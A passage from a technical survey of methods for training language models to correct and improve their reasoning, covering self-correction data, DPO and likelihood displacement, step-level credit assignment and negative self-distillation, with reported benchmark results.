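More data of any kind might have produced the same improvement, so An and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they added ordinary traces until both training sets had the same number of tokens. Training with corrections still scored higher, at 83.5% against 82.1% for the largest model. In the other, they kept only the fixed solution from each correction and used it as an ordinary trace. Four of the five models did better with the full corrections, so the discussion of the mistake seems to help beyond what the fixed solution provides.

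The differences are small. A gap of 1.4 points is about 18 test problems, and each reported score comes from the best of 20 saved versions of the model. The consistency of the gains across models is better evidence than any single gain. The models wrote no corrections during the test, so the experiment shows better first attempts but doesn't test whether the models can repair bad ones.

### Errors in the pretraining data

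Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model would correct itself mid-solution if its pretraining data contained mistakes followed by corrections. They generated grade-school problems and solutions with a program, so they knew where each error was. Before each step, with probability *p*, the program inserted the start of a calculation whose inputs were not yet known, followed by a marker meaning "go back". In the baker problem, the trace might begin to define the number of rolls left, go back, and work out the total first. Starting a calculation before its inputs are known is also the most common mistake models make on these problems.

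The program could insert another error after each one, so the average number of errors per correct step is *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, or *p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5, the data contains one error for every correct step on average.

Data with mistakes and their corrections worked better than flawless data. On problems with 23 operations, when the training problems had at most 15, it raised accuracy from 78% to 94%. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one with errors in its data saw fewer problems. Masking the errors made almost no difference. Average accuracy over all the tests was 97.5% without a mask, 97.7% with one, and 91.8% for flawless data.

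Half the steps in the data contained an error (*p* = 0.5), but the model didn't learn to make these errors. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the errors. Suppose a step has two correct continuations and eight possible wrong ones. At *p* = 0.5, each correct continuation has a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one about 0.06, so a model that picks the most probable continuation still gets the step right. At *p* = 0.2, the trained models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. The argument fails for an error that always takes the same form. If "26" came after "3 × 8 =" in half the traces before being corrected, it would be as probable as "24".

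Detecting errors was much easier than correcting them. Even when a model had been trained on error-free solutions, a small classifier applied to its internal states predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated, though it detected only about 60% of the model's errors. When the researchers used the classifier to delete suspect sentences and sample new ones, the model's accuracy on the hardest problems rose by only about two percentage points.

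Teaching correction after pretraining was also difficult. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters and freezes the rest, did not teach it to a model pretrained on flawless data. Full fine-tuning did, but needed about as much data as pretraining. An and colleagues saw a milder difference between the two methods. As they added more corrections, full fine-tuning kept improving the model, while a memory-saving form of LoRA improved it only slightly.

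Real mistakes may not be necessary. Ye and colleagues got nearly the same benefit from copying a later step of the correct solution, inserting it too early and then going back. This procedure requires no understanding of the solution, and some of the inserted steps are not errors, because the order of those steps did not matter.

### Imitating a correction and earning a reward for one

SCoRe, a method that Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to revise its own solutions. The model writes a solution and then a revision, and learns from both instead of copying corrections from a stored dataset.

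Training on a stored dataset has some weaknesses as a way to teach self-correction. The model in training may make different mistakes from the model that produced the data. It can also lower the loss on a stored second attempt without using the first. If the target after "26 − 10 = 16" is a complete correct solution, the model can learn to solve the problem outright without getting better at finding errors.

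Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Your Own Mistakes*, directly compared imitation with reward. During GRPO training, their method (TAPO) picks problems on which the model has both succeeded and failed. The model receives one of its failed attempts alongside a correct one. It copies the failed attempt up to and including the first error, adds a phrase that signals a change of mind, and continues to an answer. The repair earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The table below shows accuracy after 200 training steps, with every run starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. HMMT is a university-run mathematics tournament.

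| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 23.8% | 14.4% |
| SFT on corrected traces | 30.6% | 20.2% | 12.3% |
| GRPO | 41.5% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| GRPO plus solutions rewritten from the start | 42.3% | 33.8% | 18.8% |
| GRPO plus corrected traces | 46.7% | 36.5% | 20.6% |

Fine-tuning on the corrected traces made the model slightly worse, while rewarding the traces that worked made it better. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the failed repairs, which fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate along with the successful ones. Imitation had helped earlier, however. Before this experiment, training on 45,000 examples built from corrections had raised the model's AIME 2024 accuracy from 23.1% to 31.7%.

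TAPO also gives less weight to tokens the model is unlikely to write. If a token has probability *p* and the entropy at that point is *H*, its weight is *p* × e^*H*, within fixed limits. When ten words are equally likely, each gets a weight of 1. When one word is almost certain (*H* = 0.1) and the trace contains another with probability 0.01, that other word gets a weight of about 0.01. A "no" straight after a step the model was confident in could easily be such a word, so the model may learn least from the point where the trace begins to correct itself. Still, removing the weights lowered final accuracy on AIME 2024 from 62.5% to 57.3%.

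### Finding the first wrong step

On-policy self-distillation pulls the student towards its teacher at every token, even in valid steps. In *Beyond Imitation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 mark the first wrong sentence in failed attempts at biology, physics and materials questions. In all three subjects, the average divergence per token between student and teacher was higher before the wrong sentence than in it (0.91 against 0.76 in physics). Training therefore put more pressure per token on the student to reword valid steps than to change the invalid one.

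The ROSD method starts the loss at the first wrong sentence. In "3 × 8 = 24. 24 − 10 = 16", it would skip the correct multiplication and start at the subtraction. The model itself locates the error. Given its failed attempt, a correct attempt and the answer, it quotes the sentence where the reasoning first fails and writes an explanation of how to fix it. This explanation replaces the full solution in the teacher's prompt.

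Qwen3-4B averaged 72.8% with ROSD, 69.9% with GRPO and 67.0% with SDPO across four sciences and a tool-use task. ROSD's score fell to 69.7% when the loss covered the whole response, and to 67.6% when the full solution replaced the explanation. With Qwen3-8B, ROSD's advantage over SDPO shrank to one point. When Zhao and colleagues tested the models outside their training domain, GRPO had the best average in all ten comparisons and SDPO the worst.

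*How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026), a study of financial reasoning, is less favourable to written explanations. Another model marks the point where an attempt goes wrong and writes a short critique, but the paper reports that the critique's content was "largely dispensable". This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding. They compared an explanation with a full solution, not with an empty explanation, so their gain could come from hiding the solution from the teacher.

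All of this depends on finding the sentence that contains the error. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites several studies in which locating an error required explicit reasoning, and Qiu and Agarwal's teachers missed most errors even when given the solution. A diagnosis can also find the right sentence but fail to correct the reasoning. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the task is to choose the fitness of a mutated protein from 0.0, 0.008, 0.691 and 1.002. The model guesses 0.0, reasoning that mutations reduce fitness. The diagnosis correctly rejects that guess on the grounds that such a mutant can keep a low fitness above zero, then concludes that the answer is 0.008. The prompt contained the answer, and the diagnosis includes no other basis for choosing 0.008 over 0.691.

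### Starting from a flawed first step

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to repair mistakes on its own. GPT-4o-mini wrote a single flawed opening step for each problem, and Qwen3-4B had to continue from it and was rewarded only for the right final answer. One such step gives each angle of a regular polygon with *n* sides as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees, which has the fraction upside down. A model could notice the error by trying a square, where each angle would come to 360 degrees.

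The researchers tested each model on 100 ordinary problems and on 100 with a flawed first step:

| Training | Ordinary problems | Flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| GRPO without flawed steps | 41% | 19% |
| GRPO with calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| GRPO with reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| GRPO with both | 41% | 24% |

Ordinary training raised accuracy on clean problems by ten points but did not improve recovery. Training on flawed steps may have helped a little, but each score in the last column has a standard error of about four points. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the overlapping error ranges rule out strong conclusions.

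They also note that GPT-4o-mini's errors may not resemble natural ones. A model can learn to reject errors it would never make and still miss its own. One sign of this problem would be that the model gives the inserted step a very low probability. The random errors in Ye and colleagues' data largely avoid this, because models solving those problems do try to calculate things too early.

### Second attempts that repeat the first

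The opposite problem is a correction that changes nothing. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, measured how often it happens. They gave two open models 24 tries at each problem and recorded what followed a wrong answer. The repeat rate is the share of next tries that gave the same wrong answer, and the fix rate is the share that were right. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the approximate rates were:

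| What the model saw besides the problem | Repeat rate | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its last attempt and an instruction to check it | 65% | 20% |
| Its last attempt and the verdict that it was wrong | 52% | 30% |
| The verdict alone | 12% | 53% |

Even when told its answer was wrong, the model gave the same answer again about half the time. It did much better when it could not see the attempt it was correcting. Olmo-3-7B showed the same pattern. Some repetition would happen anyway, because a model that misreads a problem tends to misread it again. But Qwen3-8B repeated the previous wrong answer 61% of the time when it could see the attempt and the verdict, while its independent samples matched that answer only 17% of the time.

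Feedback helped more when it was more specific. On MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, feedback that included the failed tests cut Qwen3-8B's repeat rate from 79% to 37% and raised its fix rate from 17% to 55%. A failed test shows what the program got wrong, whereas the model has to find the error itself when it gets only a verdict on a mathematics answer.

Chen and colleagues then trained the models with a method called LEAF. The teacher's prompt includes an earlier attempt and its feedback, chosen because they led to a correct answer, while the student sees only the problem. The loss is computed on the student's new solutions, so the student never learns to copy the mistake in the earlier attempt. LEAF raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.1% to 91.9%. SFT on correct solutions from the same runs, rewritten to leave out the earlier attempts, lowered it to 76.9%. SCoRe left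 it at 84.3%, but that was a small-scale run with LoRA and is weak evidence of what SCoRe can do at full size. Averaged over the models and test sets, LEAF's responses were 1.6 times as long as the original model's, which may explain part of its gain.

### Counting repairs and damage

A fix rate shows only half of what a second attempt does, because the model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let *a* be the accuracy of first attempts, *f* the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the second attempt is

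$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)f$$

If a model starts with accuracy *a* = 0.8, fixes a fraction *f* = 0.3 of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction *d* = 0.1 of its right ones, its accuracy falls to 0.78, even though *f* is three times *d*. To break even, *f*/*d* must equal *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 4 here and 9 for a model that starts at 90%. Chen and colleagues report rates only for answers that were wrong at first, so their results give *f* but not *d*. The training data can easily raise *d*. If every first attempt in a set of corrections is wrong, a model can fit the set perfectly by always changing its answer.

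Final accuracy also can't show whether corrections inside a trace help. Huang and colleagues used a larger Qwen model to judge the traces. They report a direct solution rate, the share of correct answers reached without any self-correction, and an effective reflection rate, the share of attempted corrections that find the error, diagnose it accurately and end in the right answer. On AIME 2024, the direct solution rate was 34.0% with GRPO alone and 47.5% with TAPO, while the effective reflection rate was 52.0% with GRPO alone and 63.4% with TAPO. On HMMT, the direct solution rate rose from 28.0% to 50.4%, but the effective reflection rate rose only from 33.8% to 36.8%. Most of the improvement there came from needing fewer corrections, and nearly two thirds of the attempted corrections still failed. The rates cover only problems that both trained models solved some of the time, and they depend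 on the Qwen model's judgments.

A model can also learn to express doubt out of habit, writing "wait, let me check" wherever such phrases tended to appear in its training traces. Looking at where these phrases occur would be more informative than counting them, because some doubts are justified and a count can't distinguish those from habit. A model that has learned to check its work should write "no" far more often after "3 × 8 = 26" than after "3 × 8 = 24", while one that has learned only the wording would write it about equally often after both.

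## Preference optimisation: learning from better and worse traces

Preference optimisation trains on both the wrong solution and the repaired one, whereas fine-tuning on a correction leaves the wrong one out of the loss. Developers take two traces for the same problem, mark one as preferred, and train the model to make it more likely relative to the other. The usual form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to fit chatbots to human preferences. GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, but it samples new attempts throughout training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs.

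### The loss and a worked pair

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, derive the DPO loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of how people choose between two options. Each option has a reward *R*, and the chance that people prefer trace *y*⁺ to trace *y*⁻ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(R(y^+) - R(y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

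Equal rewards give a chance of 0.5, and the chance approaches 1 as the difference grows. DPO needs no separate model to estimate the rewards. It defines a trace's reward as the change in its log-probability since training began, multiplied by a constant τ. (Most papers write β for this constant, but β already stands here for the chance that an invalid trace reaches the right answer.) The starting point is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the preferred trace wins:

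$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Take the baker problem again. The preferred trace is "3 × 8 = 24. 24 − 10 = 14" and the rejected one is "3 × 8 = 26. 26 − 10 = 16". Suppose the model gives them these log-probabilities:

| | Preferred trace | Rejected trace |
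|---|---|---|
| Before training | −12 | −14 |
| After training | −15 | −27 |
| Change | −3 | −13 |

Let τ be 0.1. Before training, both changes are zero, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred trace by 3 and that of the rejected trace by 13. The difference between the changes is 10, which τ scales down to 1, so the loss is now −log σ(1), or 0.31. That is less than half its starting value, even though the preferred trace has become about 20 times less likely (*e*³). Because probabilities add up to 1, other texts must have gained the probability these two lost, and the loss doesn't constrain what those texts contain.

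### Making pairs from an answer key

For problems with reference answers, developers can make pairs without human judges. They sample several attempts at each problem, sort them into right and wrong by the final answer, and pair a right attempt with a wrong one. A problem yields no pairs if its attempts are all right or all wrong.

Such a pair doesn't show which step was wrong. If the rejected trace is "3 × 8 = 24. 24 − 10 = 16", DPO lowers the probability of the whole trace, and the correct multiplication can lose probability along with the wrong subtraction. The exception, as Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, is when two traces begin with the same tokens. Those tokens add the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancel out of the loss, so training acts directly only on the text after the traces diverge.

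The pair also doesn't show whether the preferred trace is sound. Suppose the preferred trace is "3 × 8 = 26. 26 − 10 = 14" and the rejected one is "3 × 8 = 26. 26 − 10 = 16". The shared mistake cancels out, so the pair trains the model to write 14 instead of 16 after "26 − 10 =", which replaces a correct subtraction with a wrong one.

Most pairs will favour valid reasoning over invalid reasoning. Suppose half of a model's traces are valid, and that valid traces reach the right answer 90% of the time and invalid ones 20%. If developers randomly pair traces that reach right answers with traces that reach wrong ones, a valid trace is preferred to an invalid one in 73% of pairs. Both traces are invalid in 16% of pairs and both are valid in 9%. In the other 2%, an invalid trace is preferred to a valid one that, for example, ends with a miscopied result.

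### Iterative reasoning preference optimisation

Early attempts to apply DPO to reasoning brought small gains or even losses. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, got much larger ones with two changes. They repeated the process in rounds, as STaR does, and they added a term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping the preferred trace likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\frac{\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

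The second term is the SFT loss on the preferred trace divided by the trace's length in tokens, and they set λ to 1. Suppose the preferred trace in the worked pair has 20 tokens. At a log-probability of −15, the new term adds 0.75, for a total loss of 1.06. If the model had instead left the preferred trace at −12 and pushed the rejected one down to −24, the DPO loss would be the same, but the new term would add only 0.60. The combined loss is therefore lower for the second outcome. Training can still produce the first, since 1.06 is lower than the 1.29 the model started with.

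Pang and colleagues started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for GSM8K. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every training problem, and they made 10 pairs per problem. They added the human solution to the correct ones, so that even a problem the model never solved had a correct solution to use in a pair. In the last two rounds they raised the sampling temperature, hoping to get enough wrong answers now that the model made fewer mistakes. They also tried MATH and ARC-Challenge, the multiple-choice science questions that Jang and colleagues used.

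| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on human solutions | 63.5% | – | – |
| SFT on the preferred traces | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO alone | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the preferred traces, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the added term, round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
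| Round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |

On GSM8K, the added term raised accuracy by 11 points in the first round, using the same pairs. Running SFT before DPO did not produce the same gain. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in a single round, accuracy reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds, so fresh samples from the improved model helped more than extra samples from the old one.

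Some of the gain comes from more consistent answers. The original model already reached 70.7% on GSM8K when the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and took the most common one. The trained model reached 88.7% under the same procedure, and greater consistency alone would not easily explain that 18-point improvement.

Pang and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities of the traces in their GSM8K pairs. The preferred traces became less likely during training with DPO alone, especially when the model had first been through SFT, but more likely with the added term. The gap between preferred and rejected traces kept growing in both cases, so its size did not show which model would answer more questions correctly.

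When the researchers used SFT on only the preferred traces, the rejected traces also became more likely, and ended up almost as likely as the preferred ones. Both kinds probably share most of their format, vocabulary and steps, and SFT makes all of these more likely. Pang and colleagues suggest that SFT lagged so far behind because its loss doesn't include the rejected traces, so nothing pushes their probability down.

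All these results measure final-answer accuracy. The method never checks intermediate steps, although *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes it as penalising incorrect ones. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, a quarter of random guesses would be labelled as preferred traces. They call their method robust to this noise because accuracy still rose. But in Jang and colleagues' experiment on the same questions, accuracy rose while the reasoning got worse, so higher accuracy on these questions is poor evidence of better traces.

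### Why the preferred trace becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. They reproduced it even with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Some of the lost probability went to "No" with a space in front, which is harmless, but several forms of "Yes" also became more likely.

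The cause is how a model scores words. It multiplies a vector for each word in its vocabulary by a vector for its current internal state, and a higher product means a more likely word. Training on a pair moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors have only one dimension, for agreement, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The direction of the update is −1 − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. A step of that size lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and the score of "No" by 1, and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as the loss requires, but also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

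For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal states over all the tokens of each response, which gives a vector *H*⁺ for the preferred one and *H*⁻ for the rejected one. Their score for how similar the two look to the model is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the product of the two vectors. Pairs with a high score contributed most to displacement. The practical damage can be serious. When the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs prevented this, and did so more effectively than adding an SFT term like the one Pang and colleagues used.

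Razin and colleagues measured word probabilities and refusals, and their main experiments involve no reasoning traces. But two attempts at the same mathematics problem tend to be much more alike than two replies in a chat, so by their account displacement should occur in pairs of traces, as Pang and colleagues observed. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) adds another cause from theoretical work, which is that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones.

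Lowering the rejected response can do this much harm, so its contribution is worth examining separately. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) split the DPO update into a part that makes preferred responses more likely and a part that makes rejected ones less likely. Using saved versions of the model from training, they calculated whether each part raised or lowered the probability of the finished model's answers to new prompts.

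On prompts like the training prompts, the raising part did most to move the model towards its final answers. On prompts from a related dataset, the raising part did this early in training and the lowering part did it later. Removing either part when it seemed to push the model away from those answers made the model worse, so both seem useful throughout training. In GRPO, the lowering part mostly offset the raising part, which Wang and colleagues think keeps the model exploring alternatives.

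The DPO experiments used chat data and took the finished model's answers as the target, whether or not they were good. The evidence for reasoning comes from a version of GRPO that adjusts, during training, how strongly it lowers the probability of worse responses. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this version answered more MATH500 problems correctly than ordinary GRPO. Wang and colleagues did not assess whether the traces were valid.

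### Noise in long traces

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before a short answer, which makes DPO less stable. If people or a reward model prefer one answer to another, the loss should ideally compare the total probability of each answer, added up over every trace that could lead to it:

$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x)\, p_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many possible traces *r*. In practice, developers use the one trace that the model sampled with each answer. Suppose training shifts the log-probability of each token by an average of 0.01. The total shift is then 50 for a 5,000-token trace and 0.5 for a 50-token answer, so the loss depends mostly on which traces the model sampled and very little on the answers that the preference was about.

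Zhu and colleagues reduce the noise by mixing an update from ordinary pairs with traces and an update from pairs of answers that the model wrote with its trace left empty. The second update removes the randomness of the trace but ignores the reasoning. If the trace-based update has weight *w*, the variance due to sampled traces is multiplied by *w*². They prove that the best mixture estimates the ideal update at least as accurately as either part alone. But the formula for the best *w* depends on how far each part is from the ideal update, which nobody can compute, so in practice developers choose *w* themselves.

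They trained three reasoning models from DeepSeek on general chat prompts. Their method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.5 to 3.1 for plain DPO, and it also won more comparisons on chat benchmarks. They did not measure whether the traces were valid. The reward model that ranked the responses was given only the final answer, so traces were labelled preferred or rejected without being checked. The second update also trains the model to produce good answers without a trace. It is an open question whether this makes its answers depend less on the traces it does write.

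### Estimating what a step is worth

Training on pairs of whole traces gives every step in the better trace the same credit. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tried to find the steps that matter in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions, and fine-tuned two open 7-billion-parameter models on them. One of these models then wrote its own solutions, and the researchers kept those with the right answer. Training on these self-generated traces worked as well as training on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems.

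That advantage had a limit. When they kept the problems fixed and increased the number of self-generated traces from 10,000 to 50,000, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it fell. They blame steps that are wrong or irrelevant but don't prevent the right answer. In one example, the model has to work out how much more money Betty needs for a $100 wallet. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The model correctly adds the gifts to get 45, then writes that the total amount Betty needs is 100 × 2 = 200. It doesn't use this result. Instead, it writes that she needs 100 / 2 = 50 and subtracts 45 to get the right answer, 5. A model trained on many such traces may learn to write wrong steps like this, and on another problem it may use the result.

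To test this explanation, Setlur and colleagues collected steps that usually led the model to a wrong answer and inserted them into traces that still ended in the right one. Training on these traces made the model worse than it was before training on any self-generated data. In the examples the researchers read, it also tended to write more such steps. Inserted errors had helped in *Physics of Language Models*, but there each error was followed by a marker that signalled going back, and Setlur and colleagues describe no such marker.

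They measure a step's value by having the model continue from it many times. The value *Q* of a partial solution *s*₁, …, *sᵢ* is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the advantage *A* of the latest step is how much it changed that share:

$$A(s_i) = Q(s_1, \dots, s_i) - Q(s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model solves the baker problem in 6 of 8 attempts, which gives a value of 0.75. If all 8 continuations from "3 × 8 = 24" reach 14, that step's advantage is +0.25. If only 1 of 8 continuations from "3 × 8 = 26" reaches 14, that step's advantage is −0.63. This method scores each step without needing a person or another model to judge it.

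To make pairs for DPO, the researchers then sampled eight wrong solutions to each problem and cut each one off at the first step where the value reached its lowest point. They used the cut-off solution as the rejected trace and a correct solution as the preferred one. On both GSM8K and MATH, training on these pairs worked as well as plain fine-tuning on eight times as many problems. DPO on randomly paired whole traces did not improve on the fine-tuned model, even after they adjusted τ. Pairing each correct trace with the wrong trace that differed from it most worked somewhat better than random pairing, as Razin and colleagues' theory would suggest, but not as well as locating the bad step.

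Setlur and colleagues explain the result by proving that DPO on an idealised set of step pairs has the same solution as SFT that weights each step of the model's own traces by *e*^(*A*/τ). With τ = 0.5, "3 × 8 = 24" would get a weight of 1.6 and "3 × 8 = 26" would get 0.3. Unlike plain SFT, this weighting takes account of individual steps. *GPO* (2025) restates the theorem and reports one comparison in which DPO focused on critical steps beat ordinary DPO on every test by one to seven points, again measured by correct answers.

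The method can also find bad steps in traces with correct answers. In the Betty example, the step with 200 had a low advantage because the model was more likely to go wrong after it. When Setlur and colleagues added low-value steps from correct solutions to the rejected side, errors on MATH fell at every dataset size.

However, a step's value measures how likely the model is to succeed after it, so an invalid step can score well. If a model almost always writes "26 − 10 = 14" after "3 × 8 = 26", it reaches the correct answer, 14, and the wrong multiplication gets a high value. A valid step can score badly if it leads to a calculation the model usually gets wrong. Setlur and colleagues warn of a spiral in which a model learns to succeed after a bad step, the step's estimated value rises, and training makes the step more common. They reduce this risk by scoring each step on the best of five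 continuations, which makes the estimates less noisy and gives low scores mainly to steps the model can hardly recover from.

They demonstrated the problem on a toy task. The model receives a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead out from a centre, and must write the path from the centre to a given end. The only hard choice is the first node after the centre. A model trained by SFT for a moderate time improved sharply with step-level DPO. A model trained for too long had memorised that choice for the training graphs, so it already had a high value, and DPO did not improve the model's performance on new graphs.

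Setlur and colleagues judged their method by accuracy, step values and reading examples. They did not report what share of the model's correct answers had valid reasoning before and after training. That figure would show whether the model had unlearned bad steps or become better at recovering from them.

### Pairs that differ in one step

Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, moves the correct part of a solution into the prompt. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains that the method contrasts a correct next step with an incorrect one, given a problem and the correct steps so far. After "3 × 8 = 24", for instance, the preferred step could be "24 − 10 = 14" and the rejected one "24 − 10 = 16". Step-DPO applies the ordinary DPO loss only to these two steps, so training does not directly lower the probability of the correct multiplication.

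The soundness of the result depends on how the steps are labelled, which varies between papers that use the name Step-DPO. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Step-DPO relies on stronger language models to tell right steps from wrong ones. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses Step-DPO as a baseline, takes the labels from a process reward model, which scores individual steps. These labels reflect whether eight sampled continuations reach the right answer. A strong model can reject a false step that happens to lead to the right answer, which labels based on continuations would miss. Step-Controlled DPO avoids searching for errors by generating solutions that go wrong from a chosen step onwards.

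*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* concludes that training on preferences between reasoning steps produces more faithful and interpretable reasoning than training on final answers alone. The survey of mathematical reasoning cites better performance on word problems as its evidence for Step-DPO, but this does not show that the reasoning is faithful or valid.

Zhang and colleagues make pairs of preferred and rejected steps without an answer key or a stronger model. They use tree-of-thought search, in which the model writes ten candidates for the next step, judges whether each is likely to help, keeps the best five and continues from those. When the search ends, each step on the selected path is labelled preferred, and the alternatives to it are labelled rejected. About 200 questions produce some 6,500 pairs.

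They tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on question answering, fact checking and arithmetic. On average, their method scored 4.3 points higher than the original models and 2.7 points higher than SFT on the selected paths. It roughly matched the tree search, which takes over 50 times as long to answer a question.

Zhang and colleagues also tried DPO on whole paths from the same search, and it did worse than SFT. They attribute this to cancellation, since the paths in a pair shared the first 28% of their length on one dataset, and those shared steps received no training. But Step-DPO also leaves shared steps untrained, and there this protects correct work. Zhang and colleagues' per-step pairs more likely do better because they compare each shared step with the alternatives that the search rejected at that point.

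The preferences are the weak point, because the model judges its own steps and the final path can include steps it rated below their alternatives. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and a related measure of overlap with the reference answer, but no check of the steps. In one of their examples, training corrected the answer but left an irrelevant step in the reasoning. Asked when the author of "Annabel Lee" joined the army, the trained model first writes a question about when Edgar Allan Poe died, then gives the date he enlisted and answers correctly. The original model had the same two facts in the opposite order and answered with the date of his death.

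### Negative Self-Distillation

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model that can see the solution. Kim and colleagues found that this can remove useful doubt from the model's reasoning. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a bad teacher instead. The model attempts a problem, then writes an instruction that would lead it to reason badly on that problem, for example by telling it to act as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy of the model with this instruction in its prompt becomes the negative teacher, and training pushes the student away from it. The method needs neither reference answers nor a preferred trace.

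The negative teacher still writes ordinary English, so pushing the student away from everything it writes would damage the student's language. Pei and colleagues therefore compare it with a second frozen copy that sees only the problem. For each token in the student's attempt, they calculate a gate *G* and a penalty *L*:

$$G_t = \max\big(0,\; p_{\text{neg}}(y_t) - p_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big), \qquad L_t = \frac{G_t}{2 - p_\theta(y_t)}$$

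Suppose the student jumps to a conclusion with the word "so". The plain copy gives this word a probability of 0.3, and the careless copy gives it 0.5. The gate is 0.2, and if the student's own probability is also 0.3, the penalty is 0.12. For a full stop to which the two copies give probabilities of 0.990 and 0.991, the penalty is about 0.001. A further term keeps the student close to the plain copy, and without it training collapsed partway through.

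Pei and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on MATH problems and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks, with the models' thinking mode off. Average accuracy rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 for the 4-billion model and 6.0 for the 8-billion model. Self-distillation from a teacher given the true solution gained at most 1.1 points. On AIME 2024, the 4-billion model went from 23.8% to 35.8%. It also wrote words such as "wait" more often on competition problems, 7.5 times per response compared with 3.6. Part of the gain may come from restoring the long exploration that Qwen3 models skip with thinking mode off, although they report that their method also beat the alternatives with it on.

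Pei and colleagues attribute the gain to the gate isolating flawed reasoning, but two of their results count against this. When they replaced the careless instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, the gain was nearly as large. Those articles don't describe any particular flaw, so the useful signal may come from whatever makes the model lose track of the problem. They also found that the average gate was 2.6 to 3.5 times as large on tokens that only affect style as on tokens that carry the mathematics. That ratio is better than the 5.4 in ordinary self-distillation, but it doesn't suggest that the penalty falls mainly on mistakes. The other evidence for better reasoning is the accuracy figures, the counts of reflective words and a few example solutions. Pei and colleagues did not grade the steps, so they cannot say how often the tokens they penalised belonged to an actual error.

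## Checking the steps before training on them

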